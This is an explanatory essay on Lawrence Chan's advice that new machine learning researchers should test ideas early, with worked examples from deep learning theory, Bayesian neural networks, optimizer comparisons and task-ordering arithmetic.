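# Lawrence Chan's "Touch reality as soon as possible": testing research ideas early

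## What the post says and what counts as touching reality

*Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* is a short essay for people new to machine learning research. Lawrence Chan, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), posted it in early January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of that field's informal writing appears. He advises readers to find out whether an idea works, usually by running an experiment, before spending months on a plan that depends on it.

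Chan came to the subject as a PhD student at UC Berkeley. MATS's *Lawrence Chan* page names Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell as advisers, and METR's *Lawrence Chan* page also mentions the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group. Chan then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, on interpretability and on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. By January 2023 Chan had moved to METR, then called ARC Evals, which evaluates the abilities of language models. In late 2026 Chan's LessWrong profile (LawrenceC) listed Cal OES, California's emergency services office, as the current employer. Developers of advanced AI models send the office safety incident reports and summaries of their risk assessments, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

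The post grew out of conversations in the second half of 2022 with newcomers arriving in the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. Many belonged to one of two training programmes, MATS or REMIX. MATS combines seminars with mentored alignment research in Berkeley, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. MATS's *Winter 2023* page lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors, some of them from Redwood Research, in its winter 2022-23 cohort. REMIX, which Redwood first ran that winter, was a month-long programme on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

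Chan later recalled that the typical trainee had read a few machine learning papers and somewhat more forum posts, and was combining several recently learned ideas into one ambitious project, which a mentor had sometimes assigned. Such a project needs every borrowed technique to work as its paper reports. For illustration, if a project uses four techniques and each independently has an 80% chance of working as reported, the chance that all four do is about 41%.

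### Two mistakes

The post describes two ways a new researcher can go wrong. In one, the researcher reads some exciting papers, forms a large hypothesis and spends months drafting a detailed plan, then discovers that the components do not work nearly as well as expected. In the other, the researcher stops asking why anything happens and trusts experimental results alone, even when they make no sense on reflection.

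The second mistake amounts to refusing to form what LessWrong writers call gears-level models, which explain why a result occurs in terms of parts and how they interact. For example, a researcher who notes that larger training batches raised accuracy doesn't have a model until they can explain the result, perhaps by supposing that larger batches average out noise in each training step. That explanation gives the researcher a reason to try a lower learning rate next, since it should help in the same way. Without such a model, Chan writes, researchers fall into an inefficient kind of "grad student descent". The name plays on gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by many small corrections. In grad student descent, graduate students try variant after variant and keep whatever scores better.

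Chan associates the first mistake with the LessWrong and Alignment Forum community and the second with academic and industry researchers. He presents this as a stereotype and doesn't support it with a count of projects. He admits he has made both mistakes, and spends the rest of the post on the first because he considers it far more common among his likely readers.

Chan wrote the essay in about three hours as an experiment in writing fast and called it "directionally correct", so it is better read as rough advice than as a worked-out theory of research. Chan also claimed no novelty, saying that academic machine learning had largely absorbed the same ethos, "perhaps a bit too much, even". The post is now part of a loose collection, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, whose introduction says that much of the advice is addressed to Chan's past self and that some readers may need the opposite.

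### The definition, tried on cases

Chan defines touching reality as "running experiments where you check that your beliefs are right". Usually this means writing code and running a machine learning experiment. Less often, it means stating the idea in a formalism detailed enough to prove new, non-trivial theorems about it. Writing code or inventing a formalism helps, but Chan counts neither as touching reality unless the researcher gets "actual concrete feedback" on the idea.

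Suppose a researcher believes that a network with a separate memory module will learn to match nested brackets better than a standard network does. Writing a twenty-page plan that chooses datasets and sketches follow-up papers doesn't touch reality, because it can't show that the belief is wrong. Six weeks of programming may not touch reality either. If the module runs and its training error goes down, the researcher has learned only that the code works, because training error goes down for almost any network on almost any task.

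The same code becomes a test when the researcher trains both networks on brackets nested up to five deep and tries them on brackets nested ten deep, expecting the memory network to stay accurate and the standard one to fail. This might take only a tiny model and one afternoon. Chan does not ask researchers to write down a prediction, but a test of a belief needs some possible result that would count against it, and stating the expected result beforehand is the easiest way to make sure there is one.

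On the formal side, the researcher might define a "memory-bounded learner" and restate the belief in symbols. This changes little, because the researcher chose the definitions and can change them whenever they lead to an unwelcome result. Trying to prove that no standard network of a given size can handle brackets beyond a certain depth is a better test. A counterexample may turn up, or the proof may require an assumption the researcher would never have accepted at the start. Chan quotes the researcher Michael Dennis's remark that this is when the theory can begin to correct you, whereas before only you could correct the theory. The words "new" and "non-trivial" exclude theorems that merely unpack a definition.

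### Proofs that were right about the wrong thing

The post gives no example of a theorem that tested an idea against reality. Classical deep learning theory is an awkward case because its researchers proved many new and difficult theorems that turned out to have almost no bearing on the networks people were training.

The theorems were meant to explain generalization, the fact that a trained network does well on examples it never saw. Take the set H of all functions a network can compute under some setting of its weights. A typical bound states that, with high probability over the choice of n training examples, every function in H satisfies

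test error ≤ training error + C(H, n)

where C measures how flexible the set H is and shrinks as n grows. The guarantee holds whatever process generates the labels. One common measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Give each training example xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in H that agrees with those labels best, and average its score over many random labellings:

R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

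A value near 0 means that H can hardly fit noise, while 1 means that it can fit any labelling.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, based an experiment on that definition. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing any other setting. A small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million weights, matched 100% of the random training labels. It scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also matched 100% of its training set, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of random labels.

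C depends on the network and the number of examples but not on the labels, so it has the same value in both CIFAR10 runs. In the random-label run, training error was zero and test error was about 90%, so C must be at least 0.9 for the bound to hold. With C at 0.9, the bound on test error in the true-label run is 0 + 0.9, or 90%. That is true but useless, because guessing blindly among ten classes would also give 90% error, and the real test error was about 14%. In terms of Rademacher complexity, a network that fits random labels has R close to 1, and for a two-class problem the usual bound then only limits the error rate to 100%.

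The random-label run used the same training procedure, so training must be able to reach functions in H that memorise noise. The argument therefore can't be saved by assuming that training reaches only a small, simple part of H. Regularizers, the add-ons that push a network towards simpler functions, don't seem to save it either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both of the regularizers they used with Inception on CIFAR10, test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. A different family of bounds relied on uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained network changes when one training example does. Uniform stability is also a property of the training algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for both runs.

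None of the theorems was false. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that their guarantee of generalization depends on having a simple class of functions, which networks like these lack. The networks generalize anyway, and the theorems don't explain why.

Theorists responded by letting C depend on the particular trained network, for instance on the size of its weights and how far the training examples lie from its decision boundary. A network that had memorised noise might then get a bad bound, and one that had learned real labels a good one. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. As Chan (2026) recounts in *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, they trained small five-layer networks on increasingly large sets of handwritten digits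 and found that test error fell while the bounds rose.

They also had a proof, which uses inputs where a few coordinates carry the signal and many carry random noise. After one training step, a linear classifier has learned the signal and the sum of the noise in its training examples. The noise in a fresh example is unrelated to this memorized noise, so the memorized noise has little effect and the classifier labels the example correctly. But if the noise in every training example has its sign flipped and the signal stays the same, the memorized noise counts against the right answer each time, and with suitable magnitudes the classifier gets every example wrong. The flipped set is just as likely a sample as the original, so a bound that covers every classifier on nearly every sample has to allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points, even though this classifier generalizes well. A two-layer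 network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell two concentric spheres apart, showed the same pattern.

Chan published that account in April 2026, a day after a companion post on the 2016 experiment, and called the 2019 results "devastating" for this line of work. Chan used "deep learning theory" to mean only the attempt to explain networks with classical generalization bounds. The experiments in both papers took little computation. Chan was sure that the 2019 paper's main figure took less than one click on the AI button in LessWrong's text editor. Chan also wrote that no one had yet produced the kind of result that would explain generalization.

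Chan had long been disappointed with academic theory. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, Chan (2024) recalled thinking, when starting a PhD in 2018, that it had a decent chance of helping alignment, but judged that the bounds had turned out "pretty vacuous". Chan had come to favour conceptual work consisting of cheap, quick experiments and proof sketches.

Chan was at first nearly as hard on the newer theory. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan discussed a manifesto by Simon and colleagues, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and found its practical applications weak. Three days later, Chan partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading about what happens to networks as their layers become infinitely wide. There are two ways to take that limit. In the first, the neural tangent kernel,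 each weight moves so little during training that the network never forms new internal features. Chan calls the mathematics beautiful but writes that it is "definitely not how neural networks learn"; ordinary finite networks can outperform their kernel versions. In the second, mean-field theory, a different scaling lets the weights move far enough for features to develop. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers built a framework for deep networks that covers both limits, and derived from it μP, a recipe for taking training settings tuned on a narrow network and using them on a much wider one.

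That recipe works when engineers try it. Chan credited the tradition with predictions that held up in practice, but still maintained that the 2016 and 2019 results were damning for the older bounds and that the new work answers different questions.

The kernel theorems and the theorems behind μP are equally well proved, so proof doesn't explain the difference between them. A proof tests whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and it can show that a concept behaves in ways nobody intended. Finding out whether a trained network satisfies those assumptions requires testing the network. Chan's clause about theorems is therefore sound when the belief being tested is about the formal object itself. For example, Nagarajan and Kolter's proof refuted the belief that bounds of this type can explain why a particular linear classifier generalizes. When the belief is about why real networks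 work, someone still has to check the premises, which researchers did in 2016 by shuffling the labels and running the same training script.

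## Why testing early helps and why researchers put it off

The most basic of Chan's four reasons for testing early is that a newcomer's ideas are probably bad. Machine learning relies on a lot of tacit knowledge, and people who haven't absorbed the main results often propose things that can't work, for reasons they don't yet know. In a companion post from early 2023, *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan wrote that nearly all researchers start with badly worked-out ideas and improve with practice.

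This only favours an early test if the test is short compared with the project. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, the idea has an 80% chance of being wrong, and a one-week test would expose half of all wrong ideas without rejecting any good ones. Testing first then takes one week and saves an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 12 = 4.8 weeks. For a researcher whose ideas are wrong only 10% of the time, the same test saves an average of 0.6 weeks, which is less than the week it takes, so it isn't worth running. The argument is therefore strongest for beginners, the readers Chan had in mind.

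The companion post has some loose evidence against a beginner relying on a senior researcher's verdict instead of testing an idea. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and scored each one's promise on a ten-point scale, both as it seemed when they met and as it seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most scores were between 5 and 8. One of the two people who now scored highest had originally seemed below average. This is at most a hint that quick expert verdicts are noisy, because the scores are for people rather than ideas and the researcher reconstructed the first set from memory.

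The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda commented on Chan's post that the most important reason to test early, in his view, is that experiments help researchers come up with good ideas in the first place. Someone who has spent time with real results has seen odd things they can investigate. If Nanda is right, the calculation above underestimates the benefit of testing, because it includes only the benefit of ruling out wrong ideas, and testing would also help a researcher whose first idea was sound.

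Chan's next reason is miscommunication. A researcher explains an idea, a colleague responds, and both wrongly believe the colleague understood. Chan thinks this happens often in new subfields without standard terminology, and that the resulting feedback can be worse than none. The companion post describes the reverse case, where a senior researcher dismisses a reasonable idea because a newcomer explained it badly. Chan therefore recommends bringing at least a toy example to anyone outside the project. This is a good argument for being concrete, but a weaker one for running experiments. A worked example on paper could expose the misunderstanding just as well, and it wouldn't count as touching reality by Chan's definition.

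In December 2024 Chan added motivation to his reasons for testing early. He wrote that most researchers need to produce concrete results, even small ones, to keep going, and guessed that he had missed this because he had been thinking about projects and not the people doing them. But early tests of bad ideas mostly produce negative results, so this benefit depends on whether the researcher can treat those results as achievements.

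### Published claims and borrowed tools

Chan's two remaining reasons concern other people's work. Published claims may be wrong, or true only in the setting where they were tested. A method from an honest paper may also fail when someone else tries it, because its authors left out an assumption or a detail of their code. Chan thinks deliberate deception is rare and that most of these problems arise because it is hard to get machine learning algorithms to work reliably.

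Later work on language models gives some idea of how large the problem can be. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated small models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. Several of these groups had started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all the models with the same software and type of GPU, and on the smaller benchmarks they repeated each run with ten random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the standard deviation across seeds.

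| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but in the re-evaluation none of the three was significantly better than the starting point. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly. FastCuRL's gain on the 2024 problems mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems, which suggests overfitting to familiar benchmarks.

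The 2024 benchmark has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two runs of the same model would differ by about 7 points or more roughly a third of the time. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. A group that ran its new model once on its own machines and compared the score with one from another paper could easily report an improvement that didn't exist.

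Other claims held up, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found large gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by stronger models. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, solved 30.5% of the 2024 problems, against 12.3% for the model it started from, and the improvement carried over to the 2025 problems. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when applied to models that hadn't already been trained this way. The study covers a fast-moving subfield with tiny benchmarks, so its failure rate is weak evidence about machine learning in general. It is a reason to re-run a claim, as Chan did in 2026 with a paper about parameter counts, but not to assume the claim is false.

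### When an idea feels like the only one

Chan suggests three causes for researchers putting off early tests and illustrates them with his own early projects. All of these projects went badly, and he doesn't compare them with any that began with a quick test. The examples show how delay can happen, but not how common it is or how much time a test would have saved.

One reason researchers put off testing is that they believe ideas are scarce. In late 2016 and early 2017, Chan spent a month on tree-structured recurrent networks with attention. A standard recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. A tree-structured one combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, following the grammar, and attention lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. It seemed clear to Chan that language should be tree-shaped, and he had no other machine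 learning ideas. He spent most of the month struggling with an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, and ran few new experiments. The field instead moved to language models that drop the recurrent part and keep only the attention.

Chan thinks he would have noticed the problem much sooner if he had trained small models on toy tasks where the tree structure ought to help. That is plausible. If the tree network had lost on a task designed to suit it, he would have had good reason to stop. But a win would have shown little about English, and the researcher Scott Emmons warned in the comments against relying on toy results for this sort of idea.

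Chan took the diagnosis from *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022), which the alignment researcher John Wentworth had posted on LessWrong three days earlier. Wentworth describes a young researcher, Alice, who spends months on her first big idea. When problems appear, she looks for reasons to discount them, because the idea feels like her greatest intellectual achievement and losing it would leave her with nothing. Wentworth had done the same. In high school he believed he had found an efficient way to factor large integers, noticed that one step didn't work, and told himself the step was unimportant. Shortly after college he lost a couple of thousand dollars on currency trades based on another big idea.

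Wentworth thinks it is a mistake to advise researchers to care less about their ideas, since most people can't do so at will and will feel worse when they fail. He suggests that Alice keep her idea for now and look for others. Once she has several, it will be easier for her to see the first one's faults.

Wentworth writes mostly about people who cling to an idea after the evidence has turned against it. Chan extends the point to the time before there is any evidence, when a researcher with only one idea would rather polish it than risk finding out it's wrong. The remedy doesn't suit everyone. One reader of Wentworth's essay dropped ideas far too easily, had more than 10,000 words of unpublished drafts, and envied Alice's persistence.

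### Trusting the papers: Bayesian networks at CHAI

The second reason Chan gives for delayed testing is deference to authority. His example is one of his first projects at CHAI, on active value learning, in which a system learns what a person wants by asking questions. It chooses each question by how useful the answer is likely to be. To choose well, the system has to track what it is uncertain about.

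An ordinary neural network has a single setting of its weights and doesn't track how many other settings would fit the data equally well. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w. After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w), which favours settings that explain the data. The prediction for a new input x averages over all of them:

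p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Where plausible settings disagree about x, the prediction is spread out, and a question about x is worth asking.

For all but the simplest networks, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Chan's project used variational inference, which approximates the posterior p with a simpler distribution q(w), adjusted to be as close to p as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p). The common "mean-field" version treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own bell curve.

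Assuming that weights are independent can understate uncertainty. For example, two weights in a Gaussian posterior might each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, because the data determine their difference but not their overall level. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. Its standard deviation is then about 0.31 instead of 1, which is too small by a factor of about three.

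Chan and many others at CHAI were enthusiastic about these networks after reading impressive papers published by impressive professors from 2015 to 2017. The networks proved much harder to get working on value learning tasks than the papers suggested, and after several months the project had produced nothing. A few months later, a research engineer at CHAI tried many of the algorithms, including the one from Chan's project, on toy four-dimensional distributions and found that they often failed to approximate them. In four dimensions, a researcher can check the result against an answer found by other means, so a failure points to the inference method or its settings rather than value learning. Chan concluded that he could have saved himself a lot of effort by trying some toy problems first.

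Nobody can now check that result. When a commenter asked whether anyone had written it up, Chan replied that he didn't think so, and doubted he could find the code, let alone get it running. But other researchers published similar tests around the same time and later.

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten inference methods on problems small enough to plot. The reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. On one problem with a single input, the reference's 95% prediction intervals contained the correct value 86% of the time. The figure was 46% for Bayes by Backprop, a popular mean-field method from 2015, and 32% for another method from the same year.

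They also found that a common way of scoring these methods can hide the failure. On a problem with a gap in the training data, one method had a better average test log-likelihood than the reference (−0.25 against −0.42), although its uncertainty inside the gap was far too small. Its average prediction happened to be good there, so the score did not penalize its overconfidence. Even if every number in such a paper is accurate, a newcomer could therefore wrongly expect the method's uncertainty to be trustworthy.

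CHAI's use of the networks was particularly demanding, because the system used its uncertainty to choose which data to collect next. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested a similar task. Their programs repeatedly saw a situation, chose an action and learned the reward for only that action. Bayes by Backprop ranked in the bottom half across the datasets, and all three of its versions did worse on average than an ordinary network that didn't estimate uncertainty.

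Riquelme and colleagues tested the independence assumption on a linear model, for which they could solve the mean-field problem exactly. The exact solution always beat Bayes by Backprop, and cutting training short did far more harm than assuming independence. Bayes by Backprop was also very sensitive to its settings. On the Statlog dataset, its losses were 12.6% of those from random choice with settings the researchers had guessed were reasonable, 1.9% with settings tuned on that dataset, and 25.3% with settings tuned on a different one. This is close to what Chan means by tools that fail for unstated reasons, and a researcher who ran a toy test with the wrong settings might have rejected a method that could work.

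Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on larger networks, using 512 specialised chips, and treated the result as a reference for the posterior (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). On CIFAR-10 images, mean-field inference chose the same class as the reference 88.8% of the time. A group of 50 separately trained ordinary networks matched the reference 91.5% of the time, even though many researchers don't regard such groups as Bayesian. Although the mean-field network approximated the posterior poorly, it was still more accurate than a single ordinary network, at 86.5% against 83.4%.

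Izmailov and colleagues also examined a published finding that Bayesian neural networks predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the posterior. They ran the original code without data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, and the effect vanished. The finding was real in its original setting, but it came largely from the augmentation.

More recent papers disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude from the 2021 results that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the reference. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, call the usual approximations "rather crude and often insufficient" and consider sampling more promising. But *The Architecture and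 Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which variational inference generally gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, could reach good accuracy and a chosen level of coverage only with finely tuned settings.

The published tests make the CHAI engineer's result easy to believe, but they don't establish that bad inference made Chan's project fail. It could also have failed because of bugs or too little tuning. The cause may not matter much for the advice, because testing Chan's version of the algorithm on a small problem with a known answer would have shown within days whether it worked.

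### Tedium and procrastination

Chan thinks the biggest cause of delay is aversion to tedious work, or "schlepping". Cleaning even a simple dataset is dull, while thinking up ideas and discussing them with colleagues is fun and often much easier. On another active value learning project, he put off the experiments, and in effect the whole project, for six weeks because he dreaded the fiddly parts.

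His worst case was a paper that a conference had rejected explicitly because it lacked a study with human participants. The study would have been simple, but Chan didn't want to run it and dropped the project. He adds that this was during the pandemic, when he was feeling very gloomy, so tedium wasn't the only cause. The example fits the essay's argument less well than the others, because the paper was already written and nothing in Chan's account suggests that its idea was wrong. Delay lost him a publication here, whereas in the Bayesian project it led him to spend months on something that couldn't succeed as it stood.

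Chan says he improved with practice, as he found that he had been overestimating how unpleasant the work would be. Nanda reported that he had several times put off an experiment for days or weeks, then finished it in one to three hours and learned something really useful. Chan concedes that a researcher can overdo it and do nothing but low-value drudgery.

Nanda, though, thought the main cause was plain procrastination. Even when he knew exactly which experiment to run, he rarely had a reason to run it today rather than tomorrow. Chan agreed that this was probably true, but replied that it explains why people put off any task, not why they would put off an experiment more than, say, writing up their ideas in a Google document.

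Chan is right that a cause that delays all work equally can't explain why testing in particular comes late. But the two explanations work together, because a researcher with no deadline will drift towards the more pleasant task, which for most people is writing the document. If so, a deadline could bring the experiment forward even for someone who never learns to like testing. Nanda has had some success setting his own deadlines. He drops everything else for an afternoon and tries to finish one self-contained task as fast as he can, though he finds that this doesn't work for tedious jobs that take days or weeks.

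## How to test an idea sooner

Chan's first piece of advice is to find whatever is most likely to make a project fail and test that first. He usually knows many of the ways a project could go wrong, so he tests for as many as he can early, and sometimes tries directly to show that the project can't work.

His other three methods make such tests easier to run or to think of. Researchers can build a toy example, a small artificial problem that keeps only the feature the idea depends on. They can replace a part that is hard to build with a mock component, a simple stand-in. And they can find good collaborators, which helped Chan more than anything else, because other people spot the obvious test of an idea much more easily than the person who had it. A collaborator may also share code or run the test.

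Nanda suggested other methods in the comments. One is to explain the idea to other people, even if they wouldn't be good collaborators, who are hard to find. If the explanation exposes a confusion, the researcher can try to resolve it by coding a small model. Another is to learn good tools and practise running many quick experiments. Nanda can test a hypothesis about GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in a few minutes, and wouldn't bother nearly as often if it took hours. He also recommends imagining that the plan has failed and asking why, since each plausible answer is something to test.

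A reader of the post pointed Chan to two terms from the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein. "Vectoring" means identifying the most important uncertainty, and "velocity" means testing it quickly. *Velocity in Research*, a set of Bernstein's course slides, describes them as two skills that a researcher uses together in short, repeated cycles. Nanda's practice with tools improves velocity, and his exercise of imagining failure is a form of vectoring.

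### Which step to run first

Chan refers readers to an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt for the reasoning behind testing the most likely failure first. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) is about projects with several parts that must all succeed. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw the earlier work away. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, since a part can seem hard only because it is long. A tricky calculation may take days and still be almost certain to succeed, so a short, unfamiliar task should usually come before it.

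A short derivation gives the best order. Suppose step i takes time tᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and the researcher stops at the first failure. The expected time is

E = t₁ + p₁t₂ + p₁p₂t₃ + …

Take two neighbouring steps, A and B, and let P be the probability that everything before them succeeds. Together they contribute P(t_A + p_A t_B) if A goes first and P(t_B + p_B t_A) if B does. Swapping them changes nothing else, because the later steps still depend on both succeeding. A should therefore go first when

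t_A + p_A t_B < t_B + p_B t_A, which rearranges to (1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B

Expected time is lowest when the steps run in decreasing order of (1 − p)/t, the chance of failure per unit of time. In any order not sorted this way, some neighbouring pair is the wrong way round, and swapping that pair saves time. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits three researchers with finding this rule independently between 1960 and 1969, and a review, *Sequential testing problem* (2025), gives the same rule for any system that works only if all its parts do.

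Steinhardt sorts by a slightly different quantity, λ = −ln(p)/t. He assumes that a failure can appear at any moment during a step, at a constant rate, whereas the derivation above assumes that it appears only at the end. Under his assumption, the researcher spends less than t on a step that fails, and the average time spent on a step is (1 − p)/λ. Dividing 1 − p by that average gives λ, so the two rules differ only in the assumption about when failures appear.

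The two versions can put tasks in a different order. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a 30-minute task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should go first, because its ratio is 0.20 per hour and the long task's is 0.15. If they appear at a constant rate, the long task should go first, because its ratio is 0.23 and the short task's is 0.21.

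Both versions give the same order for this invented project:

| Step | Weeks (t) | Chance of success (p) | (1 − p)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | 4 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| Train the model | 3 | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| Test the core idea on a small problem | 1 | 0.40 | 0.600 |

Testing the idea first, then training, then cleaning takes 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 4 = 3.48 weeks on average. The reverse order takes 4 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 1 = 7.61 weeks. Either way, the project has a 30% chance of success and takes eight weeks if it succeeds. The difference comes entirely from projects that fail, which take an average of 1.5 weeks in the first order and 7.4 weeks in the reverse order.

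Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and sorts tasks into rough groups, which is often enough. In this example, training should come first only if the researcher thinks the idea is more than 93% likely to work.

### Mock components

Researchers often can't use the better order in a real project because some steps depend on others. They can't train a model before cleaning the data, or test an idea about a trained model before training it. *Time-critical testing and search problems* notes that finding the best order in a closely related scheduling problem becomes computationally hard once some steps have to wait for others.

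Mock components let a researcher test an idea without waiting for the real ones. In the invented project, the researcher might test the core idea in the first week by using a public dataset that is already cleaned and a model that is already trained. The difference between the two orders is 4.13 weeks, so if the mocks gave as clear an answer as the real parts, the researcher could spend up to four weeks building the mocks and still save time on average.

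Chan's example is a study of debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which models argue opposing sides of a question before a judge. A researcher with a new debate protocol could first test it with people in place of the models. Chan thinks this probably gives a weak upper bound on how well the protocol can work. If skilled people can't help the judge reach the right answer under the protocol, models that argue less well probably can't either. This assumes that people are better debaters than models, which was a safer assumption in January 2023 than it is now. A researcher who plans to fine-tune a large model on the protocol could also start by carefully prompting an existing model, and in 2023 Chan suggested OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

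The human debaters provide what Steinhardt calls a ceiling, an estimate of the best possible performance. The prompted model serves as a baseline, a quick estimate of what an easy method can already do. Steinhardt also builds ceilings by cheating, for instance by letting one component look at the test answers. If the whole system still performs badly, that component isn't worth building properly. Both he and Chan warn against using a stand-in for the part they are most uncertain about. If the open question is whether fine-tuning can teach a model to debate honestly, an experiment with human debaters won't answer it.

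### Toy problems and realistic ones

A toy example saves time by removing complications unrelated to the idea. Chan looks for the smallest case that would show the idea is right. In a full-scale application, results may take a long time, and a mistake in some unrelated detail can invalidate them.

Scott Emmons objected that this is bad advice for ideas that are mainly empirical, such as a change to a network's architecture. He would spend "basically zero time" on toy experiments for those, because improvements on toy problems often disappear on real ones. In his experience, many reinforcement learning papers describe methods that don't really work, and the researchers either tried them only on toy problems or left out harder tests that the methods failed. He recommended testing on tasks as varied and complex as possible.

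Emmons still wanted the easiest experiment that would be informative, but distinguished simple experiments from toy ones. Prompting text-davinci-003 is simple because it uses a real language model and skips only the fine-tuning. A tiny or hard-coded language model is a toy. Chan accepted the point and added a footnote to the post saying that researchers need more than toy results.

Bayes' rule shows how much a toy result is worth:

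P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) P(good) / [P(pass | good) P(good) + P(pass | bad) P(bad)]

Suppose 20% of a beginner's ideas are good, and good ideas pass a toy test 90% of the time. If bad ideas also pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance that an idea is good from 20% to only 27%. If a more realistic test still passes 90% of good ideas but only 10% of bad ones, a pass raises the chance to 69%. Failing the toy test lowers the chance to about 6%, so toy tests are better for discarding ideas than for confirming them.

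Research on optimizers suggests that Emmons's warning also applies to experiments on small but real language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns each training error into a change in a network's weights. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers have reported that a new optimizer reaches the same result 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and measured speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to match the alternative's loss.

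No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The smallest models showed that speedup, but it shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Many claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used setup, changing only AdamW's learning rate made it up to twice as fast. Stopping a run early could also mislead researchers, because the loss curves of two optimizers sometimes crossed late in training.

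Other researchers dispute that the advantage has to shrink. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the μP recipe for scaling training settings and also adjusted weight decay with width. Muon and two related optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the gain quickly vanished. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon still beats AdamW when training uses large batches of data, in experiments that included a 72-billion-parameter model. But in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough initial training data, AdamW does better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter.

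A result that holds for a small model may not hold for a large one, and the reason may be poorly chosen settings rather than a poor idea. When testing a claim about scale on a limited budget, it is better to run the same comparison at two or three model sizes than to repeat it at one.

### Checks that take minutes

In an April 2026 post, Chan wrote that the advice he most often gives junior collaborators is to do quick sanity checks. These tests take a few minutes and would expose an obvious error, and most need no new experiment.

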